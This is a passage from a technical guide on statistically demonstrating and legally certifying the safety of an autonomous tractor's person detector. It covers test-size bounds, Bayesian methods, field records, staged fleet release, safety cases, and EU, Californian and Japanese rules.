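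Testers also need to compare the dummy with real people. With the tractor parked and its wheels blocked, volunteers can stand, kneel and lie at measured distances, and testers can then put the dummy in the same places in the same light. If the network detects the dummy in all 300 cases but the volunteers in only 285 of 300, it misses people 5% of the time, and a perfect result with the dummy in the driving test would not reveal this.

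## What failure rate a limited number of field hours can support

Staged tests are measured in encounters, but field work is measured in hours, and in most of those hours nobody comes near the tractor. The rule of three from the first section also applies to hours. After T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/T per hour, so supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 tractors that each work 500 hours a year needs six years to collect them. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or nine and a half years.

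### Why some hours count for less

As with encounters, field hours support a claim only about the software version and conditions they come from. A tractor tested on a single farm may encounter the same few workers in the same jackets all year, so its performance on other farms remains largely untested. Similarly, hours on bare soil in March don't test whether the tractor can detect a person half hidden by maize in July.

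Many field hours also don't test whether the network detects people, because nobody is in the tractor's path. Suppose someone is in the path once every 200 hours (an assumed value for a quiet farm). A 1,000-hour year then includes five encounters, and detecting the person in all five rules out only miss rates above 45%. The network may also miss people without causing an accident, because most people step aside. If one person in ten doesn't, as in the earlier example, the network fails to detect ten people on average for every one the tractor hits.

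### Splitting the risk

Instead of waiting for accidents, the team can multiply how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the tractor fails in it. With a person in the path once in 200 hours and a miss rate of at most 1%, the bound is

(1/200) × 0.01 = 0.00005 per hour,

or one missed person in 20,000 hours. Showing this directly would take 60,000 hours without a miss. Showing the 1% takes 299 encounters, which a team can stage in a few weeks.

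A second sensor lowers the figure further. If a lidar also misses 1% of people, independently of the camera, both miss the same person in one encounter in 10,000, which gives 5 missed people in 10 million hours. But dust can blind both. If 10% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the lidar, the joint miss rate is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109,

and the result is about 5.5 missed people in a million hours, eleven times as many. Buying a lidar that misses only 0.1% would barely help, because shared causes account for 5 of the 5.5.

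The miss rate of each sensor is the easiest of these inputs to measure. The encounter rate varies widely between farms. The farm in the earlier example had 20 encounters in a 1,000-hour year, or one every 50 hours, and the farm with pickers had one every 5 hours. Counting the tractor's own detections doesn't give the encounter rate, because the count leaves out the people the tractor missed.

The share of misses with a common cause is the hardest to measure, because only encounters that end in a miss provide data on it. At a 1% miss rate, 3,000 staged encounters yield about 30 camera misses. If the lidar also fails in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the common-cause share runs from 2% to 27%, which gives between 1 and 13 missed people per million hours. The calculation also covers only missed people, so it leaves out cases where a tractor slides on wet ground or drives off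 while someone is climbing onto it. Both have happened with mining trucks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A manufacturer usually knows something about its tractor before the first field hour, but the rule of three does not use that knowledge. Bayesian inference expresses it as a prior, a set of probabilities that the assessor assigns before the test, and updates the prior with the results. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify a prior in that much detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the unjustified details strongly affect the answer.

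Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. In the version described by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also states a floor that no machine can beat, since tyres burst even on a vehicle with perfect software. Many priors fit these statements, and the method picks the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. For a claim that the failure probability is at most p, and n trials without a failure, this confidence is

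C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In the worst case, every good system has a failure rate exactly at the goal, and every bad one has a rate just above the claimed limit, where a test is least likely to expose it.

One of the paper's examples concerns industrial and agricultural vehicles, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. The same numbers suit the example tractor, whose permitted miss rate is one in 1,000 encounters. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the true rate is at most one in 10,000. A detector at that rate has a 92% chance of getting through 830 encounters without a miss, and one at the permitted limit has a 44% chance. After a clean run, the confidence is

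0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95.

The tractor therefore needs 830 encounters instead of the roughly 3,000 required by the rule of three. With a prior confidence of 50% it needs about 3,300, and with 10% about 5,700, so a weak prior makes the method stricter than the rule of three. No number of failure-free encounters can support a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

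Zhao and colleagues accept several kinds of prior evidence, including failure-free simulation, verification of a simple safety subsystem, and the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that later proved sound. On the tractor, the lidar checker and its stop logic are the best candidates for such verification. For the camera network, 90% prior confidence in a miss rate of one in 10,000 is hard to defend. A company selling its first driverless tractor also has no earlier models to count. Encounters used to form the prior can't be counted again in the test.

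### Credit for last season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives partial credit for evidence from earlier conditions, whereas assessors often count it in full or discard it. In its example, a car has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving, down from 14%. With these inputs, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the winter replace about 120 in the summer. Other inputs would give a different ratio, and the credit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The paper states its theorem without a proof.

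The argument only works in the direction of easier conditions. A manufacturer that tested in stubble can't claim that tall maize is no worse.

Fair confidence that a new environment is no more dangerous than the last can be too weak to reduce the testing needed there. In a road example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to support the claim there. Extending the claim to a second city requires no further miles if the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, and 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident. At 80% confidence, it requires about 170 million miles, more than the first city needed, because the assessor began with 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal for the first city but has only the weaker comparison to rely on for the second.

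### Objections and replies

The prior is the obvious part of the method to criticise. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the method, but also recalls how badly such confidence can fail. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of not starting properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop and his colleagues reply that anyone who authorises a first trial already has some confidence in the machine, and the method requires them to express it as a number. This is a fair reply, but a manufacturer can also start with the 830 encounters it can manage and work backwards to the 90% prior it needs. An assessor should therefore ask for the prior and its evidence before the test begins, and also calculate the result for a prior of 50%.

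Another objection is that trials are rarely independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to assessors who doubt independence, and found that this doubt can eventually undermine the confidence gained from failure-free runs. A very long record without failures could mean that the tractor is safe or that its trials were all alike, and more trials of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations.

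Bishop and colleagues would let a fleet grow in steps, with each period of safe operation justifying a larger fleet. The sharpest criticism comes from the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), which argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk, and that the evidence for each step should come from the safety case instead of from miles without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues answer that their calculation limits the risk of each step to a level somebody has accepted in advance. They also expect the method to work best for small fleets in closed places such as mines. A fenced field is more like a mine than a street, so the method is more likely to work there, although the farm workers inside the fence may not have accepted the risk.

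### Testing the hard cases more often

Importance sampling saves tests by staging difficult encounters more often than they occur, then correcting for it. Each result counts in proportion to

weight = share in real work / share in the test.

Suppose people in thick dust make up 1% of real encounters but half of a 200-encounter test. The tractor misses ten of the 100 people in dust and none of the others. The raw miss rate is 5%, but each miss in dust has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 10 × 0.02/200 = 0.1%. If dust really makes up 5% of encounters, the same test gives 0.5%. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the figure for dust, which someone has to measure on working farms.

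The 100 encounters in clear air also rule out only miss rates above 3%, and clear air makes up 99% of the work. Importance sampling is efficient when the team knows where the failures are, but it gives little protection against a failure in conditions that everybody thought were easy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such accelerated methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model.

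### Near misses and interventions

Near misses and supervisor interventions are much more common than accidents, so a team can learn from them sooner. They are good for finding faults, but they are a biased measure of safety, and Zhao and colleagues advise against using them as one. Supervisors sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and they miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. As the machine improves, they also trust it more and pay less attention, so interventions can fall faster than the danger does.

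A careful supervisor can even prevent a field test from showing whether the tractor would have detected a person in time. The example tractor must detect a person by the time it is 10 m away from them, but if the supervisor always presses the stop button at 12 m, it never gets that close. Fifty such encounters produce 50 interventions and perhaps no usable result on the miss rate.

To learn anything from a braking event, the team has to use the log to reconstruct what the tractor would have done without braking, because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. The answer depends on the model the team uses. The log also has to record whether each failure was a needless intervention or a missed danger. In an invented example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded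 only four failures would not distinguish this case from four false stops, which would waste an afternoon, or four missed people, which could mean four deaths. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

It is also unsafe to assume that a falling intervention rate will keep falling. Even if interventions have halved with each of the last five updates, the sixth can make the tractor worse, and the fitted curve won't show it until something goes wrong.

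### What the field records contain

There is little public evidence. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reported the clearest figures for tractors, which come from Monarch, a Californian manufacturer with a temporary permit for driverless operation. Army Technology gives the hours for one experiment in RACER, an off-road programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2021. Mining has the longest record, which *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews.

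| Record | Exposure or count | Supervision | Who reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch tractors | Over 1,300 hours in two years | Human supervision required | The manufacturer | Number of people encountered |
| RACER, third experiment | 24.6 hours, 396 km, 12 vehicles | Safety operator in a chase vehicle | DARPA | Number of interventions |
| Haul trucks, Western Australia | 53 incident summaries, 2010 to 2021 | Control room | Mines, through the regulator | Hours driven |

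Monarch reported no accidents, injuries or close calls in 1,300 hours. Taken at face value, that record gives an upper bound of one failure in about 430 hours. If the tractors encountered a person once every 200 hours, they would have met six or seven people. California's workplace safety agency found the data too few to conclude that an autonomous tractor is as safe as a human operator, though Monarch had claimed only 760 hours by then. According to Agri-Pulse, officials later criticised the trial for not delivering enough data, although the agency had set the requirements for collecting them. A trial like this could yield far more evidence if the permit required a count of encounters, false stops and interventions for each software version.

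RACER's published figures show progress in speed and distance. The first experiment had more than 40 runs of about 2 miles at just under 20 mph (DARPA, 2022). The third had more than 55 driverless runs of 4 to 11 miles at about 25 mph, and the programme manager said the teams had reduced "any interaction with the vehicle", but not by how much (DARPA, 2023). In the fourth, the vehicles covered over 150 miles at up to 30 mph on ground that was new to both teams (DARPA, 2024), which is better evidence than the same distance on a familiar course. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes vehicles crossing complex terrain "without human intervention" in the final tests, but it gives no counts either. Even if nobody had intervened in any of the 24.6 hours, the upper bound on the intervention rate would be one in 8 hours.

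### Mining trucks

About 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and some mines have used them for more than a decade. How much safer they are depends on the comparison. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examined 998 incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. Driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours and manned trucks 968, a difference of about 11%. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate over four years. According to AMSJ, BHP claims 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without autonomous trucks.

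These figures can all be correct, because one compares trucks by incidents per hour, one compares years and one compares mines. Only the first separates driverless from manned trucks at the same site, so it is the best guide to the effect of automation. But it counts incidents of every kind, without separating minor ones, such as scraping a bank of earth, from serious ones, such as crushing a car. Pascoe and colleagues also found that the hazards had shifted from drivers' awareness to the condition of the road and objects on it.

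The regulator's summaries illustrate this shift. In 18 of the 53 incidents, a manned vehicle entered the path of an autonomous truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. In one, described in WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck turned at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. Ten trucks lost traction on wet roads. One was driving down a 7° ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide, and it stopped against a bank of earth. The engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed, although Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that braking hard in a slide was the best response.

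WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which two trucks that had stopped because they lost their radio link drove forward while operators were trying to board them. A perfect person detector would not have prevented the slide, and the boarding incident was a failure of the restart rules.

The mining record can't supply a failure rate for tractors, because drivers of other vehicles in a mine's autonomous zone have a screen showing each truck's planned path, while a picker or a child in a field does not. Mining does have better incident reporting. Mine operators notify the regulator, and WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) is part of a monthly series. No comparable public series seems to exist for driverless farm machines.

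### Releasing the tractor in stages

If nobody can collect 3 million hours before the first sale, the manufacturer can limit what each group of tractors may do until the evidence catches up. A plan for the example tractor might look like this (assumed values):

| Stage | Permitted operation | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fenced field, 1 m/s, observer with a stop button | 300 staged encounters without a miss |
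| 2 | Fenced field, 3 m/s, observer with a stop button | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| 3 | Ten tractors on ten farms, one crop, one region | 5,000 hours without a missed person |
| 4 | More tractors, same crop and region | Continued monitoring |

Civil aviation offers a precedent for the last two rows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that flight tests can support a claim about the first six months of a small fleet, but not about an aircraft type's whole life. Experience from those six months then helps to justify the next six, with more aircraft.

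Bishop and colleagues calculate how large the next step in operating hours can be. If an assessor starts out 92% confident that the machine has no dangerous design fault, then after a period without a mishap the assessor can be 95% confident that the machine will have none over a further period five times as long. The 5,000 hours of stage 3 would then justify 25,000 more, enough for 50 tractors to work 500 hours each. With a prior confidence of 82%, they would justify only another 5,000.

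For the tractor, even 82% looks too generous. If a tractor encounters a person once every 200 hours and just meets its permitted miss rate, it misses a person every 200,000 hours on average. Over 25,000 hours, the chance of at least one miss is 12%, not 5%. It may be reasonable to believe that a simple lidar checker in a mown field is faultless, but a manufacturer that has calculated a miss rate should use it to limit the fleet.

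A growing fleet also uses up the covered hours faster. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run safely for two years at a restricted site, which would cover the same five for another ten years. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the covered period drops to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

The plan has to state its stopping rule before the first stage starts. Suppose the team intends to pass stage 2 after 3,000 encounters without a miss, but the tractor misses once. The team decides this was bad luck and continues to 4,750 encounters, which would have been enough if the plan had allowed one miss from the start. Allowing both routes raises the chance of passing a tractor with a miss rate of one in 1,000 from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further exception raises it again.

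After one confirmed miss of a person in the field, every tractor with the same network should stop, since they all share the fault. But someone has to notice the miss, and a person who stepped aside may never report it. The tractor can save a recording whenever the lidar stops it for something the camera network didn't detect, and the manufacturer can check these recordings each day. The recordings won't include people whom both sensors missed, so stage 3 also needs observers on some of the farms, or workers who carry position trackers.

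The tractor must return to stage 2 for a new crop, region or season, with staged encounters in the new conditions. It must also return there for a new network, after the replay comparison. If a tractor is approved for September stubble, the team can't begin its trials in tall maize until the following summer, and a network update in the middle of that summer may prevent them from finishing the trials that year.

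## Assembling the safety case and meeting the rules

By now the manufacturer of the example tractor has operating limits, test logs, timing reports and fault tests. A safety case connects them in a structured argument that the tractor is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which each claim branches into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence.

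### A short case for the example tractor

The claim "the tractor stops for a person within its operating limits" allows no failures, so no number of tests could support it. A version that tests can support is: within its operating limits and at up to 3 m/s, the tractor stops in time in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters with a person who is visible from 10 m or more. It depends on five sub-claims (the results are invented):

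| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tractor works only within its limits | Slope map, brake test, visibility check | The ground at the gate is like the rest of the field | A wet hollow has less grip |
| The network detects the person by 10 m | 3,750 staged encounters without a miss | The staged people resemble real ones | Nobody staged a posture that workers use in July |
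| The stop command arrives in time | 40 sessions at full load, slowest inference 54 ms | The test load was the heaviest possible | A later video update adds memory traffic |
| The tractor stops within 2.1 m of braking | Measured stops on a 10° slope | Friction of at least 0.4, no unbraked implement | A farmer hitches up something heavier |
| The fallback acts when a part fails | Fault injection on slopes and in turns | The team thought of the important faults | Dust blinds the camera and lidar together |

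Writing out the safety case shows that the earlier requirement gave the network the tractor's whole allowance of one failure in 1,000 encounters. If each of the five sub-claims fails that often, the tractor can fail up to five times in 1,000. The manufacturer might therefore allow the network 0.8 failures in 1,000 and everything else 0.2. By the rule of three, the network then needs about 3,750 test encounters without a miss instead of 3,000.

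Doubts also add up. If the team is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

The most widely used template for the network's part of the case is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It combines ready-made argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is for networks that learn offline from labelled examples, which fits the example tractor, and teams carry it out alongside development.

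AMLAS has six stages. In the first, the team takes the safety requirement and the operating limits from the vehicle's design. In the second, it turns them into requirements for the network, covering performance (detecting a person by the time they are 10 m away) and robustness (doing so when the person kneels in dust). In the third, it specifies what the data must contain and checks that they do. In the fourth, it trains the network and explains why it chose that one. In the fifth, it tests the network on data the developers haven't used, and in the sixth it checks the network again on the vehicle.

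*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole AMLAS process to a car's pedestrian emergency brake. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, so a small manufacturer should expect a lot of paperwork. The result also depends on the operating limits supplied to the first stage. If they list only standing adults, a team can complete all six stages and still have a tractor that runs over kneeling adults.

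UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle, including maintenance, software updates and the people around it. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the team has to deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard sets no pass mark for detection or braking. So far it has mainly been used for road vehicles, so a farm team has to add hazards such as a worker under the cultivator.

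UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements from vehicles in service that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The example tractor's permitted miss rate is based on 20 encounters a year. If the fleet's logs show more encounters than that, the permitted rate falls, and the tests that were sufficient at launch may no longer be enough. *Autonomy, AI Perception and Safety* (Nayanar, 2021) also includes a stage after deployment in its framework for evaluating perception on farm vehicles, and reports a trial of the framework on a prototype mower.

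### The case against safety cases

People whose job is to argue that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A team whose tractor has run for one season without an accident could easily make the same assumption.

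The usual remedy is to have someone outside the project try to show that the tractor will hit a person. This challenger needs the raw logs, including those of abandoned test runs, and enough money to stage a few encounters the developers haven't seen. Because the manufacturer normally pays the challenger, unresolved objections should stay in the safety case, where the buyer or an authority can read them.

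A manufacturer can also measure how thorough the challenge was by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. Suppose the challenger finds 12 real errors and eight of the ten planted ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the challenger found about 80% of them, so there were about 15 in total and about three remain.

### What the AI safety documents ask

ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, in January. It covers three uses of AI, all of which could apply to the tractor. The person detector puts AI inside a safety function. The lidar checker is a conventional safety function that guards a machine under AI control. A developer might also use AI to write or test the safety software. The report's guidance isn't limited to one industry, so it is relevant to off-road vehicles. The certification company Nemko points out that the report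 contains no mandatory requirements.

Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, engineers are meant to use part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, which for a tractor would include ISO 25119. BSI, the British standards body, says the document also covers security threats and gives details specific to machine learning. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains worked examples. No final version seems to be out yet, so a manufacturer can't claim compliance.

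ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't formally apply to tractors. Its advice on data and safety arguments is still useful to tractor developers, but a certificate for a road-car detector would be weak evidence that the detector can find people in maize.

### Which European law applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) explains that the old directive assumed a driver or operator and set no requirements for autonomous machines.

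The new regulation excludes tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, the EU's separate approval law for farm and forestry vehicles, but it does cover machinery mounted on them. Regulation 167/2013 defines a tractor partly by its pulling work and partly by a design speed of at least 6 km/h. The example tractor works at 11 km/h, so it is probably a tractor in law, but a weeding robot too slow to meet that threshold is machinery. The tractor law also regulates the driver's seat and field of vision, and these rules are hard to apply to a machine without a cab. A manufacturer should get a written decision from the approval authority on which law applies before designing the machine around either one.

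For autonomous mobile machinery, the Machinery Regulation accepts either a closed-off zone or devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets someone watch it remotely, stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. That person must be able to see the working area, directly or by video, before using these commands. The machine must not operate while the function is inactive. This seems to rule out letting the machine carry on working after it loses its radio link, which was one of the options for handling a lost link.

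### Does a frozen network need an outside assessor?

Most machinery manufacturers assess their own products. But a manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, when a safety function relies on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This applies both to components sold separately and to systems inside a machine. The requirement would clearly cover a person detector that kept learning on each farm.

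The example tractor's network is frozen, meaning it stops learning before sale. The preamble to the European Union's regulation exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes certain automated functions, which appears to exempt a frozen network. Intertek (2025), a certification company, reports a broader reading in which a system trained before sale is still covered if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training. Intertek would gain work from this reading, but the preamble gives some support for it. Its reasons for requiring outside assessment include dependence on data and opacity, which still apply to a frozen network.

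Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission guide's editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions by October 2026 and were still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) includes a sheet on the two self-evolving categories, so a manufacturer can at least ask a notified body how it applies them.

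If freezing does exempt a network, a person detector could, oddly, face stricter rules when sold as a separate safety component than when built into the manufacturer's own field robot. The separate component belongs to another category, in which the manufacturer may assess it alone only by following harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance) that cover all the relevant requirements. The built-in detector may fall into neither category, in which case the manufacturer would do its own assessment. Given the doubt, paying for an outside assessment is cheaper than discovering after launch that the law required one.

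### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The AI Act would have added a second set of technical requirements for AI in machinery, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Tractors under Regulation 167/2013 were already on that list. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

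The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Field robots must meet the general machinery requirements from January 2027, and until the AI requirements apply, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act as they become available. Under the amendment, a person detector counts as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, but a weed-mapping network normally doesn't if it only helps the farmer spray less.

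### California and Japan

Since 1977, California has required that moving self-propelled farm equipment "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (Hampton, 2025, *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*). In August 2024 the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, clarified that driverless machines may run when no field workers are present, because the field is then not a worksite under its jurisdiction. For example, orchard sprayers from the Californian firm GUSS can then run with one person in a pickup truck watching up to eight of them.

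In the review that followed, a committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators met three times, once for a field demonstration in Salinas, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Considering Autonomous Equipment for Agriculture* had described proposed limits that machines already working in other states far exceeded. The review doesn't appear to have produced a new rule. As of November 2026, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* announces a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026 and lists the affected sections of the code as to be determined.

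Cal/OSHA's permission applies only when no workers are present. Nobody can fully enforce that condition, as in Felske and colleagues' wheat example, so a Californian safety case still needs the encounter tests.

Japan relies more on guidance and testing. Its agriculture ministry first issued safety guidelines for self-driving farm machines in 2017. NARO's test assumes that an operator supervises from in or near the field, so a tractor supervised by phone from another town would need evidence beyond that test.

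### What a change does to the evidence

After a change, the team has to decide which parts of the safety case still hold:

| Change | Evidence that survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Brake tests, hazard analysis, unused test recordings | Encounters, engine comparison, timing, monitor settings |
| New camera | Brake tests, hazard analysis | Encounters, lens dirt, exposure and readout times, camera faults |
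| New compiler | Perception results, if the replay matches | Engine comparison, timing at full load, a few live approaches |
| New crop | Engine comparison, brake tests on the same ground | Hazard analysis, encounters, lidar checker, false stops, timing in the busiest scenes |
| New implement | Perception results, if the view is unchanged | Stopping distance, blocked views, minimal-risk condition |

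A team that tests every retrained network by replaying 3,000 recorded approaches will eventually pass a bad one by luck. Such repeated testing is practical because replaying 3,000 approaches of 8 s each takes under seven hours. If the team tries 20 networks that each miss one person in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming independent results. Each release therefore needs to be tested on new encounters that played no part in choosing the network, and the team has to report how many candidates it tried.

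Under European law, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to machinery after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices affecting the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A dealer who fits a different detector to a field robot could be making such a modification. The definition excludes a manufacturer's own planned update, however badly it affects detection, so it can't replace the table above.

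The European Union also requires the machine to identify its safety software at all times and to keep a log of safety software uploads for five years. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must store data on their safety decisions for one year. A machine that makes ten decisions a second would produce 36 million records in 1,000 working hours. Assuming 100 bytes per record, these would take up 3.6 GB, but saving a picture with each one, at an assumed 1 MB, would take 36 TB. A practical compromise is to keep every decision but save pictures only around stops and conflicting sensor readings.

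### Reporting and recall

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities in each member state where it sold the machine. The AI requirements due by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

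The law does not specify how many missed people make a detector non-compliant, so the manufacturer has to set a limit in advance. During the staged release, one confirmed miss stops every tractor with that network. After that, a fleet of 500 tractors, each encountering people 20 times a year, would have 10,000 encounters a year and miss ten people on average at a miss rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, the probability of 16 or more misses in a year is about 5%, so 16 is a reasonable limit for halting the fleet based on the count alone. Any injury, or two misses with the same cause, should halt it sooner. The manufacturer should also investigate every miss it learns of, because it won't learn of them all.

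A radio command to halt a fleet reaches only the tractors that have a signal. A safer design permits each tractor to work for 24 hours at a time, so a tractor that loses contact can finish the day's work but can't start again once its permission expires. On farms with poor reception, this will sometimes idle a tractor with no fault, which is another reason to state in the operating limits that the tractors need coverage.

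### An acceptance table for reviewers

A reviewer can use the following table to decide whether a safety case is ready for approval. Strong evidence in one row can't make up for a weak result in another. For example, a fast computer doesn't help if the network fails to detect people.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Sign of a weak result |
|---|---|---|
| The operating limits suit the farm | A quantity, a threshold and a way to notice a breach for each limit | "Good visibility" or "no people present" |
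| The network detects people in time | Misses per encounter at the required distance, on farms outside the training data | An accuracy score per frame |
| The vehicle runs the network the team tested | Replay of raw recordings, with misses counted for each condition | Equal average scores, or an engine that each tractor builds itself |
| The response is fast enough | Hours at full load on a hot production computer, timed from light to brake pressure | An average time or a frame rate |
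| A proof supports the claim | The inputs, property and assumptions it covers, with checks on those assumptions | "Formally verified" and no further details |
| The fallback works | Fault tests with time limits set beforehand, including a disabled checker | Tests only on flat ground, or no figure for false stops |
| The whole tractor stops | Real stops on the steepest permitted slope, with varied dummies | One barrel on pavement |
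| The failure rate is low enough | Encounters for each software version and a stopping rule set in advance | Accident-free hours with no count of people met |
| Updates keep the tractor safe | Repeated tests for each type of change, with new encounters | The same test set since launch |
| The tractor may legally operate | A written decision on which law applies and who must assess the machine | A certificate for one component |
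| Someone has challenged the case | An independent reviewer's objections and the answers to them | No objections on record |
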